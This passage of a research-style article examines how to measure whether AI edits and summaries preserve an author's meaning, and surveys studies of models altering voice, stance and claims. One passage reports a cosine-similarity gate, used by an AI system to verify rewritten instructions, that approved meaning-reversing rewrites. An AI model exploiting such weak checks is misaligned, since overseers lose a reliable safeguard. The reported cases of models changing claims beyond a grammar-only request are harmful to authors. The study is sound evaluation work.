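cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Here ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated texts usually score much lower.

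The similarity score depends heavily on topic and wording. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are both about the color of a horse. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports scores for a long sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of the two sentences raised it to 0.98.

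Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a program that a working AI system used to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The program approved any rewrite whose cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that broke the original meaning, and it approved all of them. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608.

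This happens because one new word is often enough to reverse a text's meaning, while a faithful restatement may replace nearly every word. In Frias's texts, natural reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original (shared words divided by all distinct words across the two texts), and full restatements had about 0.06. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal overlap, the two best of nine embedding set-ups ranked the paraphrase as more similar to the original 79% to 90% of the time. So embeddings carry information about reversals, but a fixed cutoff can't use it because real edits differ in how many words they keep. The audit used only ten pairs of texts per condition and one annotator.

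Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from these scores. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three models rewrite 300 personal stories and found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90, against 0.22 for random pairs. Van Nuenen took this as confirmation that the rewrites changed form rather than content. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same embedding model, MiniLM-L6-v2, on edited essays and interpreted the shifts as changes in meaning. Neither inference is safe, because a high score shows only that the rewrite is still about the same subject, and a large shift could come from new wording alone.

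Embedding similarity could catch an output that is about a different subject from the source. It might also catch a failure of what Hancher called programmatic intention, the plan to write a certain kind of thing, for example if a eulogy is rewritten as a press release. But it is a poor guide to the author's position, such as whether they supported or opposed a cycle lane.

### Entailment, questions and claims

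One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment checker is a model that takes two passages and estimates the probability that the first entails the second. SummaC, a method from 2022, applied such a checker to pairs of sentences. In its simplest version, it finds the source sentence that best supports each output sentence and averages the results:

score = (1/*m*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*(*s*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ)

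Here *E* is the estimated probability that source sentence *s*ᵢ entails output sentence *t*ⱼ, and *m* is the number of output sentences.

The program has to check entailment in both directions. "The lane has probably made Mill Street safer" doesn't entail "The lane has made Mill Street safer", so a good checker would flag the light edit. But if an author writes the confident sentence and the system adds "probably", the source arguably entails the output, and the checker would pass the edit even though it weakens her claim. Checking whether the output also entails the source would catch this.

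Question-answering checks generate questions from the output, answer them once from the output and once from the source, and compare the answers. They find only the changes that their questions cover. The question "Was the author right to vote against the lane?" would expose the reversal, but "Did the lane make the street safer?" might not expose the light edit, since a program could answer "yes" both times.

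The most informative approach is to split both texts into single claims. Precision is the share of the output's claims that the source supports, and recall is the share of the source's claims that the output keeps:

precision = supported output claims / all output claims

recall = source claims kept / all source claims

The cycle-lane paragraph makes six claims:

1. The lane has probably made Mill Street safer.
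2. It cost the market some customers.
3. The council took nine years to paint it.
4. The council is usually slow.
5. The author voted against the lane.
6. She now thinks that vote was wrong.

Each output also makes six claims. The light edit overstates the source's first claim and keeps the other five. The reversal contradicts the first and the last. The clumsy version keeps all six.

| Measure | Light edit | Reversal | Clumsy version |
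|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance (lower is closer) | 1 | 8 | 34 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (lower is closer) | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Claim precision | 5/6 | 4/6 | 6/6 |
| Claim recall | 5/6 | 4/6 | 6/6 |
| Source supports every claim | No | No | Yes |

Claim-checking ranks the versions correctly, but the reversal still scores 67% even though it gives the author the opposite opinion. The measure gives the nine years of painting as much weight as her verdict on the lane. Evaluators could give more weight to the claims that matter most, and the author is the obvious person to identify them.

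Precision and recall are equal here because no output adds or omits a claim. An output containing only the first source sentence would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/6. Low recall may be fine in a short summary that keeps the important claims, but it would be a serious failure in a copyedit.

A list of claims also leaves out how the claims relate to each other. The lost customers appear in both the source and the reversal, but the author conceded the point against her own case, while the reversal uses it as another charge against the lane. Irony is also a problem, because a checker that misses it in "usual haste" would think the council is usually quick and mark the reversal's "as slow as ever" as an error, though that is one of the few things the reversal gets right. Claim-checking with a good checker covers the part of active intention that consists of asserting things, but it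 mostly misses how the author wanted readers to take those assertions.

FActScore, an influential 2023 method that splits text into claims, checked biographies against outside evidence, so it measures truth, not faithfulness. If the author is mistaken about the nine years, a faithful edit keeps her mistake, perhaps with a query in the margin.

Such checkers agree with people more on some texts than on others. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared trained detectors and language models with human labels on four collections of summaries. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries a checker passes and the share of unfaithful ones it catches, so guessing scores 50%. On the hardest collection, FaithBench, the best model working without examples reached 68.8%. It reached 84% when they also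 showed it nine other summaries of the same article with the errors marked by people. Newer models would presumably do better, but an author with a new manuscript couldn't give them such examples, because nobody has yet marked the errors in other summaries of it.

FaithBench is deliberately difficult, because its makers chose articles on which earlier detectors had disagreed. Checkers can also fail on ordinary but unfamiliar material. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested measures on short highlights from hotel descriptions and reviews, and found that simple measures such as word overlap outperformed most of the trained ones. Frias tried an entailment model in place of the failed cosine check. It ranked faithful rewrites above broken ones 83% of the time on one set of texts, but only 53% on a second set from a separate writing session. The second set had only 40 texts, so the true figure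 could be much higher or lower.

Agreement with human annotators is an imperfect standard for measuring faithfulness. Researchers usually define a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether annotators apply that rule when they give a whole summary one label. They had five language models score each sentence, then compared the human labels with each summary's average and lowest scores. The labels matched the average better for all five models on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five models on the other two.

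The researchers also looked at summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. On one benchmark, a human reviewer confirmed 24 of 27 flagged sentences as real errors. People seem to forgive one bad sentence among several good ones. An annotator who does this might approve the light edit, and a checker trained to agree with her would learn to approve it too.

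### Stylometric distance

Stylometry describes style statistically, by countable features such as function words ("the", "of", "but") and sentence length. Its best-known distance is Burrows' Delta. A program takes the *n* most frequent words in a collection of texts and converts each word's frequency in each text into a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the collection's average. The distance between texts *A* and *B* is the average difference:

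Δ(*A*, *B*) = (1/*n*) Σ |*z*ᵢ(*A*) − *z*ᵢ(*B*)|

Delta needs longer texts than the cycle-lane paragraph, where a single extra "the" would distort the result.

van Nuenen measured 13 features in the rewritten stories, including contractions, first-person pronouns, commas and the variety of the vocabulary. The study also included an intuitive test of whether an author's style had survived. For each rewrite, a program searched all 300 originals for the one closest in style. If the rewrite had kept its author's habits, the closest original should often be its own source. By chance, this would happen 0.3% of the time. With Delta, the rewrites of the most conservative model found their source 15.7% of the time, and those of the other two models 2.3% and 0.3%. The test would mean more if human copyeditors had edited the same stories, since nobody knows how often their versions would find their way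 home.

Stylometric distance can detect a loss of voice that embedding similarity misses, as it did in these stories. But it doesn't distinguish "I was wrong" from "I was right", which are stylistically identical. A system could imitate an author's style perfectly and still attribute opinions to her that she has never held.

Human readers aren't a simple substitute. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), students read an original post and two rewrites, then chose the rewrite that sounded more like the original writer. Their agreement was only fair by one statistic (0.303, where 1 is perfect agreement) and poor by another (0.103). The students didn't know the writer. An editor who had read the writer's work for ten years would probably judge the voice better, but few writers have many readers like that.

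### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge faithfulness if the evaluator gives it the source, the output and a question. Unlike a formula, it can consider hedges, irony and emphasis together, so in principle it can assess much of an author's active intention. In practice, its verdict depends heavily on the question.

A faithfulness check should not ask which version is better. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports a test in which six language models reviewed 504 scientific papers, along with rewrites that made the papers sound more or less confident. All six scored the less confident rewrites lower than the originals. A model asked to judge quality may therefore penalize an edit for keeping an author's hedges, even though a faithfulness check should reward that.

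Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested whether judges notice when a claim goes further than its evidence. They define two numbers for a judge *J*, a text *x* and an edited version *Tx*:

*S* = Pr[*J*(*x*) = *J*(*Tx*)] for edits that should not change the verdict

*R* = Pr[*J*(*x*) ≠ *J*(*Tx*)] for edits that should

Both *S* and *R* are necessary because a judge that approves everything has a perfect *S* of 1 but an *R* of 0. Three human annotators decided which edits strengthened a claim, so the researchers weren't testing models against other models.

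Across seven judges, the average *S* was 0.945 and the average *R* only 0.319. The judges changed their verdict 44.5% of the time when an edit extended a claim to a new domain, but only 21% of the time when an edit removed a hedge. In general, they noticed edits that widened a claim more often than edits that made it firmer, although the human annotators had agreed with each other about equally often on both (90% and 89%). These judges would usually miss an edit like the light edit of the cycle-lane paragraph.

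One remedy is to show the judge both versions at once and ask specifically about certainty. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, define the change in certainty from a source text *x*ₒ to a model's version *x*ₘ as

δ = *c*(*x*ₘ) − *c*(*x*ₒ)

where *c* is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1. Their measure of distortion is the share of texts for which δ isn't 0. Older programs that scored each text separately were bad at detecting small differences, so the researchers asked a language model which of two texts sounded more certain, without telling it which was the original. They asked twice, with the order reversed, and counted contradictory answers as a tie.

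They checked this judge against 129 people on 240 pairs of texts. Its rank correlation with the human consensus was 0.47, while the average person's correlation with the other people was 0.34. The judge matched the consensus better than a typical person did, but people agreed with each other only weakly (about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect). A judge of this quality can show that one system inflates claims more often than another over thousands of sentences, but it is much less reliable for a single sentence in an author's essay. The human check covered only single sentences, so the measure's results for whole documents are more tentative.

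Requiring more than one judge to approve an edit lets fewer errors through but also rejects more correct edits. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) planted known errors in edited reviews. One model judge accepted 58% to 68% of the changes that made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker. Requiring a second model's approval cut this to 18% or less, but the pair also rejected half of the edits that were correct according to human labels. An author might accept that many false alarms if she has ten flagged sentences to check, but not if she has six hundred.

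Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, a second model agreed with the first on 86.6% of 1,323 items, which the paper rightly describes as evidence of consistency rather than correctness. One researcher, without seeing the models' verdicts, inspected 79 edits that had passed and judged them all valid. This supports the passing verdicts, but 79 edits from one project are too few to rule out occasional mistakes.

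### Ratings by the author

Only the author knows directly what she meant. She can judge whether an output is still the kind of thing she planned, whether it expresses her view and whether it seems likely to have the effect she hoped for, so her ratings can cover all three of Hancher's intentions. Researchers need other people only to measure the actual effect on readers.

In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked nine writers to rate AI summaries of 25 of their own unpublished stories. The top rating for analysis required that a summary touch on some of what the writer had "hoped to communicate". The writers caught things that an outsider could easily miss. For example, one noted that a summary had described an ending of contemplation as one of contentment.

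Automatic measures agreed poorly with these writers' ratings of faithfulness. The correlation was 0.37 for GPT-4 as a judge, 0.20 for the claim checker MiniCheck and about zero for AlignScore, which was trained to detect unsupported content. Claude 2.1 gave full marks for faithfulness to 85% of the summaries, while the writers gave them to 27%. Those models are long obsolete, so the figures are weak evidence about current judges. But an author's own rating is still the right standard for testing a new judge on subtext.

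Authors' ratings have problems too. One of the writers in that study praised a summary because "it did analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done". The writer can't have intended that analysis, at least not consciously. An author who reads a polished version first may adopt its ideas and then sincerely report that she had meant them all along.

User satisfaction is a particularly poor measure of faithfulness. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay, some of them with access to a chatbot. Those who relied on it heavily said their essay was less in their own voice but were about as satisfied as those who had worked alone. A company that measures only user satisfaction would miss this loss of voice.

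### A test against stated intent

A better test would have authors record what they mean before any system processes the text. The cycle-lane paragraph's author might note that she is writing a short, wry confession for the local paper, that her support for the lane is 75 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that she is fairly sure it made the street safer. She might add that the remark about haste is a joke and that she hopes other former opponents will feel able to change their minds too. These notes would take her a few minutes and cover all three kinds of intention.

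Next, an AI system and a human copyeditor each produce a version under the same instructions. Every edit changes something, so the human version is needed to test whether the AI changes more than a competent person would. The author rates both versions against her record without knowing which is which. Separate groups of readers then each read one of the two versions or the unedited source text, and answer questions about the writer, such as what she thinks of the lane, how sure she is, and whether she believes the council was quick.

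The results for stance can be put in one number. If *s* is the stance she recorded, *r*(source) is the average estimate by readers of her own text, and *r*(output) is the average estimate by readers of the edited version, then the added error is

|*r*(output) − *s*| − |*r*(source) − *s*|

A positive result means the edit misled readers about her stance, and a negative one means it helped them understand her. Suppose her actual stance is 75, and readers guess 60 from her own text and 80 from the edited version. The edit shifted her apparent stance by 20 points but reduced the readers' error from 15 to 5. Comparing only the two texts would count this edit as a large distortion, although it brought readers closer to what she thinks.

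*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. In the main study, 1,501 British adults gave their stance on political proposals from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI model then wrote its own version from the number, the reasons or the full paragraph. The writers edited that version until it reflected their opinion, then chose between it and their own. More than 10,000 other people, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs on 29 dimensions, such as how extreme and how confident the writer seemed.

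The study shows why the author's approval isn't enough to establish that a rewrite is faithful. The writers changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and they preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. Yet the writers seemed more extreme to readers in the AI versions, and most writers had said they didn't want that.

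However, Röttger and colleagues define distortion as the difference between how readers see the writer's own paragraph and how they see the AI version. That makes the writer's paragraph the standard, but some people write paragraphs that understate what they think, so the writers who felt that the AI had expressed their opinion better may have been right. The researchers had recorded each writer's stance beforehand, so they could check this by comparing that stance with the readers' estimates for both paragraphs. This comparison would be especially useful when the AI had the full paragraph to improve or rewrite, because a paragraph that a model writes from only a number isn't an edit.

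The design would need additions for other kinds of writing, because a 0-to-100 scale suits a political proposal but can't record a joke, a concession or the mood of a story. For the remark about the council's haste, the researchers could count how many readers of each version took it literally. If a fifth of the people who read the original also missed the joke, only misreadings above that rate should be attributed to the edit.

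## What language models change when they edit

To judge whether a model changes too much, researchers need to know what a person would have changed in the same text. Abdulhai and colleagues made this comparison with 86 student essays about self-driving cars. In 2021, before chatbots were widely used, the students had revised their first drafts after reading an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts to three small, cheap models: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

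They tried five instructions: revise the essay, edit it minimally, correct its grammar, finish it from the first paragraph alone, and expand it. They ran each instruction with and without the expert's comments.

### Essays revised by students and by models

The models replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did. The Jensen-Shannon divergence averaged 0.48 for Claude's general revisions and was above 0.7 for many of GPT-5 mini's, but was only 0.2 to 0.3 for most of the students' own. The models also used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives, while the students typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%. Where students argued from personal experience, the models tended to argue from statistics and general logic. The models also made the essays more emotional, with 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones.

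Abdulhai and colleagues then used an embedding model to map every draft. The models' revisions moved the essays in roughly the same direction, while the students' own revisions varied widely. Claude moved the essays least and GPT-5 mini most. The researchers interpret the models' common direction as a pull toward one position, which for these essays was support for self-driving cars.

A text's place on such a map also depends on its wording, so some of the movement could be toward a shared formal style. Someone has to read the essays to find out whether a position changed, and the paper has worrying examples. In one, the model was asked only to "revise this essay for grammar" but removed the essay's mention of the drawbacks of self-driving cars. If the student had wanted readers to worry about those drawbacks, the edited essay would no longer give them a reason to.

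However, grammar edits shifted the essays much less than other edits did. On one of the paper's maps, grammar edits made without the expert's comments shifted the essays by 0.04 for Gemini and 0.05 for GPT-5 mini, while "minimal" edits shifted them by 0.35 and 0.24. But the instruction for a minimal edit was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", and a human editor given that instruction might also replace most of the sentences. Adding the expert's comments to the grammar instruction roughly tripled the shift on a second map, presumably because the models acted on the comments too.

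These results are good evidence that small models replace a lot of text when asked to revise it. They also show that a grammar check can change a claim. Anyone who uses a chatbot to proofread needs to know how often that happens, but distances on a map don't measure it.

### A trial with 100 writers

In Abdulhai and colleagues' other experiment, 100 Americans wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers gave 55 of them access to a chatbot, and the other 45 wrote alone. Some people with access used the chatbot only to look things up or not at all, so the researchers separated them from the heavy users. GPT-4o then judged whether each essay argued that money leads to happiness, argued that it doesn't, or stayed neutral.

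The paper's best-known result is that heavy use increased the share of neutral essays by nearly 70%. This is a relative increase based on few people. The statistical test has 69 degrees of freedom, so it compared 71 writers, the 45 who worked alone and 26 heavy users. Its reported value (t = 2.439) matches 18 neutral essays in each group, which would be 40% of the people who wrote alone and 69% of the heavy users. These counts would make the relative increase 73%, slightly more than the 68.9% in the paper, so they may be a little off. If they are right, the difference would not have been statistically significant if just two more heavy users had taken a side.

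A larger problem is that participants were randomly assigned access to the chatbot but chose for themselves whether to rely on it. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let a chatbot write the essay. The questionnaire participants filled in beforehand covered their writing habits and attitudes to AI, but not their answer to the essay question. Some of the neutral essays may therefore have expressed the writer's view accurately.

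(The paper's third part compares peer reviews written by people with reviews written by models, so it isn't evidence about editing.)

Röttger and colleagues found the opposite change. The AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. The results may differ because the models in Röttger's study always received the writer's position, if only as a number, whereas writers in the happiness trial could ask for an essay without taking a position first. Perhaps models state a position more forcefully when they are given one and present both sides when they aren't. Either tendency could misrepresent someone who mildly believes that money helps.

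### Personal stories

van Nuenen tested larger models on a more personal kind of writing. The 300 stories came from oral histories, Reddit posts and written recollections, among other sources, and averaged 244 words. In March 2026 GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, which produced 2,700 rewrites. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning. Another asked it to improve the story while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone". The last simply asked for a rewrite.

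When asked simply to improve the stories, all three models changed each of the 13 style markers in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The rewrites also used longer words and a more varied vocabulary.

The table shows the average size of the changes across the 13 markers, in standard deviations, which measure how much a marker normally varies. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.

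| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve and keep the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

Asking the models to preserve the voice reduced the average change by 32%. The choice of model mattered more, since GPT-5.4 without the voice instruction changed the stories less than Claude or Gemini did with it.

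The instruction to keep the author's voice was better at preventing additions than losses. It reduced the increase in emotion words and in word length by about 55%, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10% to 15%. Contractions, however, returned to about their original level. An author who gives a model this instruction can therefore expect it to add fewer emotion words and long words, but many of her small habits will still disappear.

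With Claude, the voice instruction also made the stories more alike. Variation among them shrank in 95% of 58 measured features, compared with 78% under the plain request. In one story, the narrator messages a stranger whose display name on a chat server is "disgusting trash", and is happy to have made the person's day better. Claude's voice-preserving version sets this "one evening" and describes the narrator's feeling as "Not proud, not accomplished", neither of which is in the original. Claude seems to have responded to the word "voice" by writing in a more literary style.

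A similar request about opinions also failed. When Röttger and colleagues added a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance, the AI versions made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme, compared with 6.2 points without the instruction. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the instruction helped.

GPT-5.4 was the most conservative model in van Nuenen's source-matching test. When the program compared patterns of letters and word length instead of frequent words, it still found the source of only 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites and under 2% of those by the other two models.

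Other research is consistent with this loss of variety. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analyzed more than 880,000 texts and had three older models rewrite thousands of texts, according to Nature Asia. They warn that models could hide clues to a writer's identity and personality by favoring common patterns. The University of Warwick says student writing became more formal and positive after 2022, based on 4,820 reports written over ten years. The timing is consistent with AI use, but the researchers didn't measure which students had used it.

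### Whether the meaning changed

Embedding similarity can't show whether the rewrites kept the stories' content, but other results in van Nuenen's paper suggest that some of it changed. Words such as "because" and "therefore" became rarer, while hindsight phrases such as "looking back" became more common. An edit that drops the reason from "I left because he lied" changes the content.

In one of the paper's examples, a health-insurance executive tells listeners "I wouldn't just shut yourself off" to opportunities for growth. Gemini changes this to "I urge you never to close yourself off to the unknown." The new advice is more forceful and is about the unknown rather than opportunities for growth.

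In Abdulhai's results, the shared direction of the shifts is more informative than their size. Random rewording would scatter the essays across the map, so the models are changing them systematically. The students' revisions show that an essay can be improved without this shift.

Together, the two papers show that models from three companies replace many authors' habits of wording with habits that resemble one another. The papers also contain clear cases where a model changed an author's claim, but individual cases can't show how common such changes are.

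### Over-correction

Needless changes are easier to count in grammar correction because human annotators have already marked the errors in the test texts. Precision is the share of a system's changes that match the annotators' corrections, and recall is the share of their corrections that the system makes. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that the standard tests, which use texts by people learning English, give more weight to precision because a wrong correction is considered worse than a missed error.

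*Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* tested seven models, first with a plain request to fix grammar and spelling. The models found many of the errors but also changed a lot of sound wording, and their precision was often below 45%. Explicitly banning paraphrasing reduced the unnecessary changes, but the models also missed more errors. With Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, the ban raised precision from 45% to 56% and cut recall from 47% to 28%.

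More specific instructions worked better. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with a plain list of what to fix and what to leave alone, plus five examples, one of which needed no correction. With that prompt, it scored 78.3 on a standard test, close to the 78.7 scored by the best model trained specially for the task. Putting several sentences into one request also reduced needless edits, though nobody has established why.

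Asking a model in general terms to edit with restraint is less reliable. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) showed a model an over-edited and an under-edited version of each sentence and asked it to avoid both faults, but the model's overall results got worse. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* uses a voting method that leaves less to the model's judgment. Requiring more agreement filters out more of the doubtful edits.

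These methods suit writers who want standard English. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* includes refined instructions for the model to correct comma splices (two sentences joined by only a comma), which novelists sometimes use on purpose. A system that treats an author's deliberate irregularities as errors can damage her voice even if it leaves every correct phrase alone.

### Repeated edits

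Authors rarely stop after one edit, and small changes add up. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* reports 25% corruption over 20 rounds. If the corruption built up at a constant rate, each round damaged about 1.4% of what was still intact. An author who compares each version only with the one before could easily overlook damage that small, so she should also compare the latest version with her original.

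A second AI edit may change a text's style less than the first, because the text is already close to what the model tends to write. Röttger and colleagues found that AI help raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident, but by only 2.6 for those who already seemed confident, and edited text may behave the same way. Each edit can still remove more content. These are only predictions, because neither Röttger's experiment nor van Nuenen's fed a model's rewrite back for another edit.

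### Putting the author's style back

An author could also let the model write and then restore her own style by hand. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested this with 81 people, using tasks such as writing wedding vows, apology letters and eulogies. Participants listed details, OpenAI's o4-mini turned them into a draft, and participants then spent at least two minutes making the draft sound like themselves. They also completed other tasks without AI, which gave the researchers samples of each participant's own style.

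The participants' edits partly worked. A program that measures stylistic similarity found that the drafts moved away from the model's style and toward the participant's own. They moved less toward other people's styles, so participants weren't just making the text sound generically human. Some changed "assistance" to "help" or replaced a sentence about a spirit whose generosity "knew no bounds" with "an amazing man". Others switched to British spelling or added religious language. Apparent typos also made the text more like the participant's own writing.

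But the edited drafts were still closer to the model's style than to the participant's. They were also closer to other participants' edited drafts than to the participant's own unassisted writing. The participants didn't seem to notice, since they rated the edited drafts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. For such tasks in future, 58 participants preferred to edit a model's draft, 20 preferred to write alone, and three preferred to use the draft as it was.

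The program may have underestimated the participants' success. It compared each draft with samples from different tasks, and a person may write a eulogy and an apology in different styles. Its scores also correlated only weakly with the participants' own ratings (0.24), so it could be measuring features that people don't consider part of their style. Still, the participants judged their style right after reading a fluent draft in another style, which may have influenced what sounded right to them. An author who wants to keep her voice would do better to write the first draft herself and use the model only for particular problems.

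### Possible causes

Van Nuenen repeated part of the experiment with more and less randomness in the models' word choice. The pattern of changes stayed almost the same, so random variation doesn't explain it.

Regenerating the whole text lets a model change every sentence, but this can't fully explain the changes models make. A model can also regenerate the whole text when asked only to correct grammar, yet the grammar edits to the student essays were much smaller than the rewrites. GPT-5.4 and Gemini both regenerated each story, but GPT-5.4 changed the style less than half as much. Regeneration also doesn't explain why different models' changes go in the same direction.

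The vague word "improve" accounts for little of the effect, most of which remained in two studies when the prompt said "rewrite" instead. In van Nuenen's experiment, the average change was 1.11 with "improve" and 1.16 with "rewrite". When a model had the writer's full paragraph, Röttger and colleagues found more distortion with "improve", an average of 6.0 points compared with 4.8 for "rewrite".

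Training on people's preferences is a more promising explanation. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings from people who compare its answers. If raters like clear, confident prose, the model learns to produce it, even for authors who want something else.

The most direct evidence that training on human feedback makes people's essays more similar comes from an experiment by Padmakumar and He, described in The Stanford Daily's *The great smoothing*. People who used a "raw" model, without this training, wrote essays about as varied as those of people who wrote alone. People who used InstructGPT, which had this training, wrote more similar essays. The repeated phrases came mostly from the model, while the parts people wrote themselves stayed varied.

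Röttger's results also fit this explanation. Writers mostly preferred the AI paragraph to their own, so a company that trains on such choices would reward the AI's style. Writers also tended to find larger changes more acceptable (a correlation of 0.68). Using a separate scoring model to choose outputs reduced the distortion of writers' stances but made writers less willing to accept the results, which suggests that some of the changes that distort a text also make people like it.

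This evidence is still indirect. InstructGPT is an early model, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the example answers and the ratings used in its further training. Researchers quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* said that the effect of instruction tuning, the training on example answers, needs more study with more models. Van Nuenen's experiment can't separate the effects of the original training text from those of later tuning. AI companies could separate these effects by giving the same essays to one model before and after each stage of its training.

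Training can also teach models to make fewer unnecessary edits. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* reports that the best specially trained grammar corrector learned from data in which the share of sentences needing no edits gradually increased.

### Writers who want the polish

Many writers want their text to sound better. Röttger and colleagues asked writers how acceptable they would find various changes to their text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Making the writing clearer scored 81 and making it more informative scored 73, but making the writer's political position seem more extreme scored 35. Readers found the AI versions 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative, so the AI made changes that writers welcomed as well as ones they objected to.

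In a follow-up, some writers read a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The notice made no measurable difference to how often they edited the AI paragraphs or how much they liked them. These writers may have accepted the distortion in exchange for clearer prose, or they may have believed the warning in general but couldn't see the problem in their own paragraph.

People writing in a second language may have the most to gain. With the AI versions, the odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high, and the odds that the writer seemed better educated were about five times as high. In a further experiment, readers also trusted writers more when those writers had used AI. An engineer whose good proposals usually lose to more fluent ones could reasonably accept some loss of voice for these benefits. Röttger's writers generally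 disliked the idea of AI changing how readers saw their background, but they were a cross-section of British adults, and second-language writers might feel differently.

AI help changed readers' impressions most when the original writing was weakest, so the writers who need the most help may keep the least of their own text. They may also find it harder to notice an unwanted change. The statistician Alex Reinhart told Carnegie Mellon University that students often can't recognize the differences between AI and human writing, so they aren't in a position to make the AI's text their own. A second-language writer may miss the difference between "suggests" and "shows". If the tool corrected only her errors, it would leave more of her choices intact. For larger changes, it could explain in her first language how the new sentence differs from the old one.

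## What AI summaries lose and add

An editor can leave most sentences alone, but a summarizer has to drop or change nearly all of them. The job has four parts: selecting what to keep, merging related points, generalizing from details, and rewording the result. A language model doesn't do these one after another, because it generates a summary token by token, but they help to describe how the summary differs from the source. An invented newspaper column shows what can go wrong:

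> The headteacher says the phone ban has transformed Hillside School. The school nurse told me she sees fewer anxious children, at least in the youngest class. They may both be right. The ban has also produced a thriving black market in old Nokias, which I suppose counts as enterprise education. But nobody asked the pupils, and a school that teaches democracy on Tuesdays might have tried some.

A bad summary might read:

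> Staff say the phone ban has transformed Hillside School by making pupils less anxious. It has also created a thriving trade in old phones, which teaches pupils about enterprise.

The columnist's main point is that the school should have consulted its pupils. The summary omits this and emphasizes the Nokias, which she mentioned only in passing. It merges the headteacher and the nurse into "staff" and attributes to them a claim neither made, that the ban transformed the school by reducing anxiety. It generalizes from the youngest class to all pupils and omits the columnist's "may". It also turns her joke about enterprise education into a sincere compliment. A better summary would be shorter: "The columnist accepts that Hillside's phone ban may be working but objects that nobody consulted the pupils."

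Careless generalizations are easy to miss in drier texts. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting invented content, gives the example of a report that use of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in one quarter. A summarizer might report only that use rose 12%, omitting the client group, region and period, so that the increase seems to apply generally.

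A summary can also mislead even when every sentence in it is correct. Suppose it reads, "The headteacher says the phone ban has transformed Hillside School. The school nurse sees fewer anxious children in the youngest class." Both sentences come almost word for word from the column, so the summary has perfect claim precision, but readers would think the columnist supports the ban. Checking the sentences one at a time can't reveal this. Someone has to ask what the author most wanted readers to take away, and whether the summary conveys it.

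Sometimes a faithful summary has to state something that the source doesn't. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) recommends, in an earnest tone, that poor Irish families sell their babies as food. A good summary adds that Swift was attacking indifference to Irish poverty. His narrator never says so, and a program that checks claims against the text might mark the addition as an error. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites research finding that people consistently use inference to condense a text, while language models mostly paraphrase. Any large model's training data includes plenty of commentary on Swift, so a model is more likely to miss the irony in deadpan satire by an unknown columnist.

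### Scientific papers

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often AI summaries broaden a study's conclusions. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were based on 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 were based on full medical articles.

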